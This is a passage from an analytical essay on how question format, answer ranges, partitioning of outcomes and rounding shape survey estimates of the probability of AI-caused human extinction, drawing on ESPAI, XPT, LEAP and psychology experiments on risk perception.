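Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011), in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, told 63 women at an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya. Half read that the risk of malaria was "1 in 200" and half that it was "5 in 1000", which is the same risk. On a scale from 1 to 7, the "1 in 200" group rated the probability at 3.8 on average and the "5 in 1000" group rated it at 3.1. The "1 in 200" group also said they would be more worried, although both groups thought malaria equally severe.

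Pighin and colleagues then ruled out some simple explanations. A chance of 1 in 12 seemed larger than 10 in 120, so people were not just comparing the number of digits in a ratio's two numbers. The ratios 3 in 48 and 10 in 160 seemed about equal, as did 2 in 5 and 40 in 100, which suggests that the effect is limited to ratios that start with 1. Describing the risk as drawing a red ball from a jar did not remove the difference, but showing a picture with one small figure for each person, and the affected people in a different colour, did. Such a picture would be impractical for the smallest answers about AI, because showing a 1-in-30-million chance would take 30,000 pages with 1,000 figures on each.

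Another team ran five more experiments and pooled them with the original ones, for a total of 1,131 people. The effect still appeared but was smaller than the first results had suggested, at about two fifths of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the ratings vary from person to person). In other comparisons, a 1-in-X chance also seemed larger than the same chance written as a percentage.

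This is consistent with the XPT follow-up, where people gave much lower probabilities in the 1-in-X format. If "1 in 200" sounds like a bigger risk than "0.5%", someone who wants to convey a risk as faint as "0.5%" sounds has to write a number larger than 200. A format that makes a given probability sound larger should therefore lead people to give smaller probabilities.

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor found this reversal within a single project, though with frequencies instead of 1-in-X. Clinicians gave lower likelihoods of violence when they answered in frequencies, such as 10 out of 100, than when they answered in percentages. But when the researchers stated the number, "2 out of 10" led to much higher perceived risk than "20%". Slovic and colleagues think frequencies are more frightening than percentages because they make people picture the patients who become violent. *Communicating Violence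 Risk*, a follow-up to this research, reports that clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely".

The reading experiments suggest a direction for the effect on AI questions, but not its size. We can't infer from a difference of 0.7 on a seven-point scale whether people would double X or multiply it by a thousand.

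### Four mechanisms and their predictions

These experiments point to four mechanisms that could affect answers about AI catastrophe. More than one may be at work in the same survey.

Respondents may start with a feeling, such as "very unlikely", and pick the point on a scale that matches it. On a scale from 0 to 100, that point might be 2%. On a scale that seems to run down to 1 in 10 million, it might be 1 in a million. If so, changing the scale should move the answers for every risk in the same direction without changing their order, as it did in Slovic and Monahan's experiment. This would also explain why several people in the XPT's public survey chose the lowest probability on the shortened list.

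If anchoring is the cause, rare examples should lower answers in both the percent and 1-in-X formats, and common examples should raise them. Changing the format without giving examples should make no difference.

Respondents who see a list of one-in-a-million events might also conclude that the researchers consider such numbers normal for AI, and that answering 5% would look foolish. The death tolls given in the lethal-events study could have worked this way too, since people may have assumed that the researchers chose a typical cause of death. If this inference explains the effect, telling respondents that a computer picked the examples at random should remove it. But an effect caused by anchoring should remain, as it did when the number came from a wheel of fortune.

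The last mechanism is difficulty with ratios. In the 1-in-X format, a larger number means a smaller chance, and the steps are uneven. Going from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 removes five percentage points, while going from 1 in 1,010 to 1 in 1,020 removes about a thousandth of one. Pighin (2023) notes that the format looks simple but that research has found it hard to calculate with. Errors can appear even when beliefs about risk are not involved. *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, by Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson, reports five experiments that found biases in how people convert proportions below 1% between frequencies, decimals and displays of dots. If this mechanism matters for AI, the 1-in-X format should produce more scattered answers and more mistakes about which of two risks is larger, but not necessarily lower answers on average.

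| Mechanism | 1-in-X instead of percent, with no examples | Rare examples added to a percent question | A test that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number line | Lower answers, if the unit suggests a lower range | Lower answers, if people take the examples as the new range | Extend the list to rarer events: answers keep the same relative position |
| Anchoring | No change | Lower answers | Show a random number: answers still move towards it |
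| Inference about the researchers | Lower answers, if people take the unit as a hint | Lower answers | Say that the examples are random: the effect disappears |
| Trouble with ratios | More scatter and more errors | No change | Fix the denominator, for example "how many chances in a billion?": the errors shrink |

Three of the mechanisms predict the same result when a percent question includes examples of rare events, so a lower median in that version would not tell them apart. The six-group experiment described earlier would show whether the unit or the examples mattered more. To find out why the examples mattered, researchers would have to add a group that sees randomly chosen examples and knows they are random.

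Trouble with ratios is the weakest explanation of the XPT result by itself. It would make answers inconsistent, but the public's medians fell steeply for both risks, and the median for AI extinction stayed below the median for extinction from all causes, as it should. Many respondents must have understood that a large X meant a small chance. The other three mechanisms remain plausible, and the existing data cannot distinguish between them.

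### Applying the results to AI catastrophe

People who estimate deaths from car accidents or cancer have read news reports and may know someone who died. This knowledge limits how far a question's format can move their estimates. AI catastrophe has never happened and has no known frequency, so format may affect estimates of it more.

The experiments give some support to this idea. The stated tolls in the lethal-events study had the most influence on estimates of the rarest causes, which the students probably knew least about. The magnifier scale did not change answers about colds, but it lowered the median for sextuplets by a factor of a thousand. That is the largest effect in any of these experiments, but the drop in the XPT follow-up was 600 times larger. The follow-up combined a new unit with a less familiar event and a list of rare examples, so a larger effect is not surprising.

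However, people can have a settled estimate without having statistics, and those who do may give the same estimate in any format. The students who judged psychiatric patients had to form an opinion of each one on the spot, which is closer to the position of a member of the public who has never thought about AI extinction.

Expertise in the subject seems to offer little protection against format effects. The scale changed the forensic clinicians' answers even though they were judging the kind of patient they saw at work. The evidence is less clear for the reading effect. Pighin and colleagues repeated their malaria experiment with 56 doctors, who gave "1 in 200" and "5 in 1000" the same average rating. But with so few doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.7 to +0.7, which just includes the 0.7-point difference found among patients. In the pooled experiments, people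 who were good with numbers showed the effect as much as everyone else.

Practice with feedback may help more. In a second experiment on the deadliness of diseases, people made estimates, were told the correct answers, and were asked to recall those answers about an hour later. The group that worked with survivors per death made by far the worst estimates at first, but its recalled figures were about as accurate as those of the other groups. People can learn to use an awkward format, at least for a short list of facts, once they see the right answers.

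Superforecasters get this kind of feedback, usually in percent, so a small change to a percentage scale would probably affect them less than it affected the students. Their practice would help less with the 1-in-X format or with very small probabilities, which their short-range questions rarely involve. Most AI researchers who answer surveys such as ESPAI have had no such training. Like the clinicians, they have expert knowledge of the subject but no special skill in putting numbers on it, so the question's format could well change their answers too.

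## Offered options, answer ranges and the division of outcomes

In the experiments about psychiatric patients, people gave lower probabilities when the scale had more options below 10%. Some surveys about AI also restrict the answers, by offering a few ranges or asking respondents to divide 100% among listed outcomes. Respondents may find no option close to what they believe. They may also infer from the options which answers are normal, and a list of outcomes can lead them to give some probability to each one, including the very unlikely ones.

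### Ranges and lowest permitted values

To average answers given as ranges, researchers usually replace each range with its midpoint. If the lowest range in a survey about extinction is 0–20%, a respondent who thinks the probability is 0.01% and one who thinks it is 19% are both counted as 10%. That is 1,000 times the first estimate and about half the second.

Recording each answer as the midpoint of its range causes the worst error when most beliefs are near zero. If 70 out of 100 people believe 0.01% and the other 30 believe 19%, the mean is 5.7% and the median is 0.01%, but a survey that records every answer in the 0–20% range as 10% would report 10% for both. Midpoints work fairly well for a range such as 40–60%, where nobody's belief can be far from 50%, but in a range that starts at zero, one belief can be a million times smaller than another. Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing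 the share of respondents who chose each range, since those shares are accurate whatever the beliefs within each range.

Ranges can also hide changes of opinion. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer to ESPAI's question about an intelligence explosion was the 41–60% range in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median belief could have moved by almost 20 percentage points over those years without changing the published result.

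A question that accepts only whole percentages has a similar effect on very small probabilities. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013 and had them choose probabilities in steps of 1%. An expert who believed an event had a 1 in 30 million chance had to choose either 0%, which means the event is impossible, or 1%, which is 300,000 times too high. A slider with whole-number steps has the same problem.

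Some forecasting websites do not accept zero either. Metaculus, where members of the public forecast scientific and political events, had a minimum of 1% for many years and later lowered it to 0.1%, which is still 30,000 times higher than 1 in 30 million. Such a minimum can only push answers up. It raises the mean a little but does not change the median unless about half of the forecasters want to go below it.

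### The Harvard event survey

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares turned ESPAI's general extinction question into a multiple-choice question with seven answer ranges, each with a verbal label. They gave it to the audience before and after a public lecture at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the lecture, which presented the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

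| Range | Label | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | Unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | Possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | Roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | More likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | Very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | Near certain | 97.5% |

Before the event, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was 50% and the mean was 50.5%. The AI researchers who answered the open version in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

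Kestin and Soares name several other differences that could explain the gap. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. AI researchers' choice of career and confidence in solving technical problems could lower their estimates. In the Harvard version, respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which removes one way humanity might avoid the disaster. AI had also advanced a great deal in the more than two years between the surveys.

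Sorting answers into ranges explains little of the gap by itself. The researchers' median answer of 5% would fall in the 5–20% range and count as 12.5%, so the Harvard coding could more than double their median, but it could not bring it near 50%. The spread that Grace and colleagues report implies that at least three quarters of the researchers answered 24% or less, whereas 57% of the Harvard audience chose 40% or more. The value given to the lowest range also matters little. At most 43% of the audience can have chosen that range, so counting it as zero instead of 2.5% would lower the mean by at most about one point.

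The labels may have had more influence, because they set a number for "unlikely" instead of leaving it to the respondent. A researcher who typed 5% into ESPAI's open box may have meant that extinction was possible but unlikely. The Harvard survey put the words "possible but unlikely" next to 20–40%, so a person with the same view who chose that label would have been counted as answering 30%.

Weak evidence suggests that the ranges and labels did not cause the high answers. People who had heard little about AI risk should be the easiest to sway, yet before the event they gave similar answers to people who knew the subject well. However, only 16 of the 89 had heard a little or nothing, and those who knew the arguments may have had high estimates for other reasons.

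The comparison between the two Harvard surveys is more reliable because the same people chose from the same options both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose by only about six points, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Because the options are ranges, a move from 59% to 61% would count as a rise of 20 points, while a move from 41% to 59% would count as no change.

### The range as a hint about the answer

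Options can also change what people think the answer is. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response Scales*, showed this by asking 132 German adults how much television they watched each day and randomly assigning them to one of two scales. One scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours".

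Both scales had a boundary at two and a half hours, so the team could compare the share of people who reported watching more than that. The share was 16.2% on the scale with short times and 37.5% on the scale with long ones. If people had chosen the option containing their true viewing time, the two shares would have been about the same.

Schwarz and colleagues think that people treated the scale as information about how much people usually watch. Few people count the hours they spend watching television, so they have to estimate. They may assume that the researchers put the typical amount near the middle of the scale. People who think of themselves as average viewers then pick a middle option. Consistent with this, people who saw the scale with longer times also thought that the average German watched more.

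If respondents read probability scales in the same way, the seven Harvard options would have encouraged high answers. Five of them were above 20%, and the middle one was 50%, which was also the median answer before the event. This match doesn't by itself show that the options influenced the answers, because an audience that already believed the chance was about 50% would have chosen the same option.

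Researchers could test for the effect by copying the television experiment. Half the respondents would see the Harvard ranges, and the other half would see a scale with several options below 5% and only one above it, such as "under 0.001%", "0.001–0.1%", "0.1–1%", "1–5%" and "5% or more". Both scales would have a dividing line at 5%, so if respondents only use the options to report beliefs they already hold, the share above that line should be the same on both. A lower share on the second scale would mean that the options had changed the answers.

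Nobody appears to have run this test on AI catastrophe. The nearest evidence is the experiment on psychiatric patients. The television result suggests that the effect can be large even when the question isn't about a strange or distant event. Watching television is an everyday activity, yet changing the answer scale more than doubled the share of people who said they watched for over two and a half hours a day.

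### Partition dependence

When respondents divide 100% among several outcomes, their answers can depend on how the researchers have split up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every outcome an equal share and then adjust the shares to fit their beliefs, but not by enough. An unlikely outcome therefore gets too much probability, by an amount that depends on the split.

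The effect appeared in five studies of separate events and quantities divided into ranges. It was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it. A related, older finding concerns diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. When researchers removed some reasons from the diagram, people should have moved all of the probability of those reasons to "all other problems", but they moved only part of it.

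A simple formula expresses the idea:

reported probability = λ/n + (1 − λ)p

Here *n* is the number of categories, *p* is the person's belief, and λ (lambda) is the weight they put on an even split. People report exactly what they believe if λ is 0, and give every category the same share if λ is 1. The table shows what people would report if λ were 0.2.

| Belief | Two categories | Five categories | Ten categories |
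|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 42% |
| 10% | 18% | 12% | 10% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| 1 in 30 million | 10.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

The formula changes a belief of 50% only slightly but greatly increases small probabilities. With five categories, a person who believes 1% would report 4.8%, and a person who believes 1 in 30 million would report 4.0%, although their beliefs differ by a factor of 300,000.

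A single answer may also reveal little about what someone believes. Suppose someone gives 5% to the worst of five outcomes. If λ is 0, they believe 5%. If it is 0.1, they believe about 3.3%, and if it is 0.2, about 1.3%. If it is 0.25, the even split accounts for the whole answer and they believe 0%.

This formula cannot hold for every format. Nobody could report less than λ/n, so a person who sees only two possibilities (extinction or no extinction) could answer 1 in 30 million only if λ were below 1 in 15 million. But that was the median in the XPT follow-up. An alternative version applies the same weights to the odds:

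reported odds = (1/(n − 1))^λ × (p/(1 − p))^(1 − λ)

With a belief of 1% and λ at 0.2, this gives an answer of 2.5% for two categories and 1.9% for five. A belief of 1 in 30 million gives an answer of about 1 in a million with two categories, so very small answers remain possible. Both versions give a lower answer with five categories than with two, but the difference is six points in the first and less than one point in the second.

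### Five outcomes compared with a direct question

Several surveys, including ESPAI, have asked AI experts to assume that human-level AI will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run effects. ESPAI's direct question about extinction has two implied categories, since the catastrophe either happens or does not. If λ and the underlying belief are the same for both questions, answers to the direct question should be higher.

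*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that began in late 2019 and asked machine-learning researchers the five-outcome question. The table shows its result and Müller and Bostrom's alongside those from ESPAI.

| Survey | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Five outcomes | – | 18% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Five outcomes | 2% | – |
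| ESPAI, 2022 | Five outcomes | 5% | 14% |
| ESPAI, 2022 | Direct, AI in general | 5% | 15.7% |
| ESPAI, 2022 | Direct, loss of control | 10% | 20.5% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Five outcomes | 5% | 9% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Direct, AI in general | 5% | 16.2% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Direct, loss of control | 10% | 19.4% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Direct, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The ESPAI means appear to support the idea, since in both years every version of the direct question produced a higher mean than the five-outcome question. For 2023, the first formula exactly matches the means of the general question and the five-outcome question if λ is 0.24 and the mean belief is 5.5%. This fit is not evidence for the formula, because two unknown quantities can be chosen to match only two means.

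Other results from the same surveys do not fit a λ of 0.24 for every respondent. Nobody could then have given less than 12% on the direct question, yet the median was 5%. The half who answered 5% or less can have a λ of at most 0.1, and the formula would then separate their answers to the two questions by at most three points. To produce the full gap of 7.2 points, the other half would need an average λ of at least 0.38. That is possible if some of them wrote 50% because they had no idea, which is the same as splitting the probability evenly between two categories.

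Grace and colleagues also report that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome, so the other 36% gave 0% to at least one of them. Under the first formula, anyone who puts any weight on an even split gives every outcome a probability above zero. The λ of these 36% would therefore have to be zero, or below 0.025 if they rounded to the nearest whole percentage. The median of 2% in Zhang and colleagues' survey similarly implies that at least half of those respondents had a λ of 0.1 or less.

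The gap between the questions also differed between years. In 2022, the mean for the general extinction question was only 1.7 points above the five-outcome mean, which would put λ at about 0.06 instead of 0.24. Dividing the future into five outcomes should have had the same effect in both years. However, the true 2022 gap may have been larger, because only 149 people answered the general question and the standard error of their mean was about 1.8 points.

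The questions also differ in wording. The worst of the five outcomes is labelled "extremely bad", which could cover lesser disasters than the direct question does and so should raise the answers. The five-outcome question also assumes that human-level AI exists, which should raise the answers of anyone who doubts that it ever will. The five-outcome answers were still lower on average, so something else must have lowered them. It may have been the number of categories, or some people may not think of a loss of human power as extremely bad.

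In Müller and Bostrom's survey, answers varied widely between groups that saw the same five outcome categories. The mean probability for the worst outcome, which they called an existential catastrophe, was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 8% among the 100 most cited AI researchers and 6% among members of the Greek AI association. The number of categories cannot explain these differences. The groups may have held different beliefs, and different kinds of people may have replied, since the response rate was 65% among the conference attendees and 10% among the Greek association's members.

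Across Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, the means for the five outcomes ranged from 13% to 28%, not far from the 20% each that an even split would give. Means like these can come from respondents who each spread their answers fairly evenly, but also from respondents who disagree with each other. If five people each put 100% on a different outcome, the mean for every outcome is 20%.

A split-ballot experiment would be a cleaner test. Half of the respondents would see the usual five outcomes, and the other half would see six, with the worst one divided into "human extinction" and "survival with a permanent loss of human power". If people report what they believe, the two parts should add up to the same total as the single category. Under the first formula, with a belief of 1% and λ at 0.2, the two parts would add up to 7.5%, compared with 4.8% for the single category. Both versions would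 also need the same description of the worst outcome, so that they differ only in whether it is divided.

### Naming, picking and rating

Asking for the probability of extinction from AI suggests to respondents that AI might cause extinction. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities avoided this by asking 1,452 British adults to list the three things they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years, without offering any options. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the research team checked its work. After weighting the sample to match the British population, the team estimated that 9% of adults would name AI.

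In 2023, the polling company YouGov gave respondents a list of possible causes of extinction and let them pick up to three. Robots or AI were picked by 17%. Rethink Priorities had earlier used a different format, asking Americans to rate the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

| Format | AI | Climate change | Nuclear war or weapons |
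|---|---|---|---|
| Naming three causes (Britain, 2024) | 9% of people | 58% of people | 42% of people |
| Picking up to three from a list (YouGov, 2023) | 17% of people | 38% of people | 55% of people |
| Rating the probability (United States) | Median of about 15% | – | – |

The 17% figure is a share of people, while the 15% figure is a probability. A person can name AI as one of the three most likely causes and still give it a tiny chance. Someone else may give AI a 15% chance but leave it out because three other causes seem more likely.

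Most people in the British survey named three causes of extinction, whereas YouGov's respondents picked about two on average from a list. Picking fewer causes should lower the percentages in the YouGov poll. The percentage for climate change was indeed lower, but the one for AI was higher, which suggests that seeing AI on the list made people more likely to choose it. According to Rethink Priorities, many people may never think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, or they may think of it but fear looking silly if they say so.

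These surveys took place at different times, and nobody randomly assigned people to a format, so events between 2023 and 2024 could also have affected the answers. Rethink Priorities asked both kinds of question in an April 2023 poll of 2,444 US adults, which covered the risk of extinction within 10 and 50 years and the most likely threats to humanity. Comparing each person's answers to the two kinds of question would show what probability people have in mind when they call AI one of the most likely causes.

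If the first of the two reasons is right, many people who give a probability of human extinction from AI are considering the idea for the first time. They would have no earlier estimate to report, so the question's options, labels and units could have more influence on their answer.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The argument about offered options has also been made about expert forecasts. One LEAP question describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and is based on which one best matches reality. On average, the experts gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The question is about AI's abilities, not catastrophe, so any lesson for extinction estimates is indirect.

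Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario involves a great deal of progress. In it, AI can do about half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The survey has no option for less progress. Bouchard argued that the three descriptions could anchor the experts, and that the lowest should have been one in which AI hardly improves.

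Connacher Murphy, one of the LEAP report's authors, replied that the slow scenario also covers anything slower, because the question asks only for the best match. He thought the panel could understand this, and said some people had claimed the slow scenario had already happened. A longer list of scenarios would have made the survey more tiring and the answers less careful. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, added that the experts gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them did not seem to think it assumed too much progress.

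Tereick's argument assumes that the options did not affect the answers, which is the point in dispute. If the descriptions made fast progress seem normal, experts would give the slow scenario a low share for that reason. Bouchard pointed out that a high share could equally be taken as evidence that the framing had not swayed the experts, so no result from a single version could reveal a problem. Murphy's reply about the best match explains how every future can be assigned to an option, but the options could still influence what people expect.

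The question had another fault, which titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, not how probable each scenario was, so the published shares are hard to use in this dispute. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening, that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will choose it if it does not. The expected share of the panel is then 36%, not 23%.

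At least one of the forecasters misread the question, and the first version of the LEAP report also presented the answers as probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute has since corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the results. The institute defended asking about the panel's future choices because researchers will be able to check those forecasts in 2030. titotal accepted this reason but recommended also asking for each scenario's probability.

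No published experiment has tested whether the three scenarios changed the forecasts, though Murphy said that the institute was testing framing effects within LEAP. One test would ask for probabilities directly and show a random half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI hardly improves. If the 23% for rapid progress were a probability and λ were 0.2, adding the fourth scenario would lower it only to about 21% under the first partition formula. A much larger drop would suggest that the experts had taken the original three scenarios as a guide to how fast AI was likely to advance.

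## Rounding to 5% and 10%

Survey respondents tend to limit themselves to a few round numbers, such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, even when they can enter any number instead of choosing from ranges. Rounding can greatly inflate a small probability. Someone who believes 2% but writes 5%, for example, reports two and a half times their actual estimate.

### Where the answers fall

For ESPAI's direct extinction questions, Grace and colleagues report the median, the mean and the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the answers. This range was 19 percentage points on the general question and 29 points on the question about losing control of AI. Both figures were the same in 2022 and 2023, although the 2023 samples were several times larger.

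Smoothly spread answers would be unlikely to match so exactly. Quartiles of 1% and 20% would produce the 19 points, and 1% and 30% the 29. No other pair of common round numbers fits. The 2023 question about the next 100 years had a range of 19.9 points, which suggests quartiles of 0.1% and 20%. The table uses these inferred quartiles for 2023. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for the December 2024 round directly, and they are also round numbers.

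| Question | Answers | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general, 2023 | 1,321 | 1% | 5% | 20% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control, 2023 | 661 | 1% | 10% | 30% | 19.4% |
| AI in general, within 100 years, 2023 | 655 | 0.1% | 5% | 20% | 14.4% |
| All three versions combined, 2024 | 1,489 | 1% | 10% | 25% | 18.2% |

If the inferred quartile is right, about a quarter of the people who answered the 100-year question wrote 0.1% or less, so many AI researchers are willing to enter a decimal or zero when they think the chance is tiny.

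The answers also varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared the 2023 answers to the general question with those of 241 language models. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%, so roughly one researcher in twenty or more wrote 0% or close to it. The individual answers are public, so anyone can count how many people chose each number.

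The published figures show a cluster at 5% on the question that divides the future into five outcomes. Grace and colleagues found that 57.8% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least 5%, and 37.8% gave it at least 10%. So 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them probably wrote 5%, since few people write 6% or 8%. The five answers had to add up to 100%, which may have encouraged round numbers. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile and the median of the combined 2023 answers to the direct questions were both 5%, so at least one answer in twenty was exactly 5%.

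### How rounding changes a median

Suppose 100 researchers have definite beliefs about the chance of extinction. Thirty believe it is 0.1%, 25 believe 2%, 25 believe 4%, and 20 believe 12%. The true median is 2%.

If respondents all round to the nearest 5%, the beliefs of 0.1% and 2% both become 0%, and the survey's median is 0%. But a person who thinks extinction is possible may refuse to write 0%, because that means it is impossible. If respondents write 5% instead, the median becomes 5%.

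| How people round | 0.1% becomes | 2% becomes | 4% becomes | 12% becomes | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 0.1% | 2% | 4% | 12% | 2% | 3.9% | 20% |
| Nearest 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 0% | 3.3% | 20% |
| Nearest 5%, never zero | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 6% | 20% |
| Nearest 10%, never zero | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |

The same beliefs can thus produce a median of 0%, 2%, 5% or 10%. Real respondents differ in how they round, and many ESPAI answers are 1% or below, so plenty of respondents do not treat 5% as the smallest possible number. But even a minority who do could raise the median, because it depends on the few answers near the middle when all the answers are sorted.

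Rounding can also hide a change of opinion. Suppose that, among the researchers who round to the nearest 5% but never write zero, the 25 who believed 2% move to 6% by the next survey and the 25 who believed 4% move to 7%. The true median triples, from 2% to 6%, but all 50 still write 5%, so the published median does not change. If they then move to 8%, they all write 10%, and the published median doubles although each person's belief rose by only one or two points.

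On ESPAI's five-outcome question, the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least 10% fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023, but the median stayed at 5%. The median alone would not have shown this sizeable fall in high estimates. By contrast, the median on the general extinction question doubled in the following round, while the mean rose only slightly.

### The share who give at least 10%

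News reports often quote the share of researchers who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. This share can change gradually when the median would jump from one round number to another, but it is sensitive to rounding because 10% is one of the most common answers. It includes everyone who believes 7.5% or more if people round to the nearest 5%, and everyone who believes 5% or more if they round to the nearest 10%. In the example above, the share was correct for people who rounded to the nearest 5% only because nobody believed 8% or 9%.

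Because 10% is such a common answer, the difference between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" also matters. For the three direct questions in 2023, Grace and colleagues report shares from 41.2% to 51.4%, which they describe in one passage as respondents giving more than 10% and elsewhere as respondents giving at least 10%. The second description must be right for the loss-of-control question, where the share was 51.4% and the median was exactly 10%. If 51.4% of people had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too.

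The share of respondents who gave at least 10% could be much larger than the share who gave more than 10%. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 round, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The other 25% must have answered from 10% to just under 25%, and an unknown part of that group wrote exactly 10%. The share who gave more than 10% could therefore be from 26% to 50%.

How much rounding matters depends on the decision. A reader of Hanania's article argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance would call for much the same policy, which is to try to make the risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller. On that view, it does no harm if someone who believes 2% answers 5%. Rounding would matter far more if people who answer 5% believe something like 1 in a million.

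### Inferring how a person rounds

A single answer of 10% does not show whether the respondent rounded it. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010) proposed looking at the same person's answers to other questions. Manski and Molinari used data from the Health and Retirement Study, which asks older Americans for the percent chance of many events, such as living to a certain age.

Researchers can account for rounding by first finding the coarsest rounding that fits all of a person's answers, then replacing each answer with the range of beliefs that would round to it. For example, several people may answer 10% to the same question but be assigned different ranges because their other answers suggest different rounding.

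| Answers to five questions | Inferred rounding | Meaning of "10%" |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 40%, 70%, 90% | Nearest 10% | 5–15% |
| 10%, 25%, 40%, 65%, 90% | Nearest 5% | 7.5–12.5% |
| 10%, 23%, 41%, 68%, 90% | Nearest 1% | 9.5–10.5% |

Someone who only answers 0%, 50% or 100% may be rounding to the nearest 50%, so their "50%" could mean anything from 25% to 75%. Once every answer is a range, the group's median and mean are ranges too. Their lowest possible values come from using the bottom of everyone's range, and their highest from using the top.

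In the example of 100 researchers, this method works if they round to the nearest 5%. The 55 people who wrote 0% could believe anything up to 2.5%, so the median lies between 0% and 2.5%, which includes the true value of 2%. But if they never write zero, the researcher would read their 5% as 2.5–7.5% and miss the true median. To allow for people who avoid zero, the researcher would have to read 5% as anything above zero and up to 7.5%. That range includes both 1 in 20 and 1 in 30 million, so it would not settle the dispute about tiny probabilities.

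ESPAI's data would suit the first step of the method. Each respondent answers questions about four technical tasks, and respondents in the fixed-years framing give three probabilities for each task. Each person in that framing therefore gives at least 12 answers from which to infer how they round.

People may round differently near zero, though. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations in the Health and Retirement Study* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022) found that about half of respondents gave finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale. So a researcher who answers 30% and 70% to questions about technical tasks may still distinguish between 1% and 2% when asked about extinction. That researcher's answers to other questions about unlikely events would be the best evidence of how they round small probabilities.

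### Answers of 50%

An answer of 50% can be a real estimate, but Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* that people sometimes write it to express uncertainty about what to answer, as they do when they say "fifty-fifty" in conversation. One sign of this is that 50% is a much more common answer than 40% or 60%. Rounding doesn't explain that difference, though it can explain why people prefer 50% to 48%.

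Answers like these have a large effect on a mean when most other answers are small. The three direct questions in ESPAI's 2023 round had a combined mean of about 16.6%. If one person in ten wrote 50% because they did not know, those answers contributed five points. Without them, the mean would have been about 13%. If those people had written 1% instead, it would have been about 12%.

The median would be less affected. If a tenth of all respondents were removed, all from the top half of the list, the median would move to what is now the 45th percentile. AI Impacts reports that this percentile was also 5% in 2023, so the published median would stay the same. Heaping hides changes of opinion, but here it would also keep a group of uninformative answers from changing the median.

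On the general question in 2023, the inferred quartiles imply that the highest quarter of respondents gave an average answer between 39% and 59% and account for at least three fifths of the mean. If many of these respondents meant "I don't know", the mean mostly measures how people express ignorance. If they meant their answers literally, a large minority of AI researchers consider extinction or a permanent loss of human power likely.

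Very high answers were less common when respondents divided the future into five outcomes. One in ten gave the worst outcome at least 25%. Nearly everyone also answered a version of a direct question, and on each of the three versions, a quarter of answers were at least about 20% or 30%. We would expect this difference if some people use 50% to mean "it happens or it doesn't", because 50% is a less natural answer when there are five possibilities. The five-outcome question also differs in wording, so the comparison is only suggestive.

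A survey can ask people what they meant. The Health and Retirement Study has followed some answers of 50% with a question about whether the person thought the two outcomes were equally likely or was just unsure, and many chose "unsure". A similar question would take ESPAI respondents a few seconds.

### Whether 5% stands for a much smaller chance

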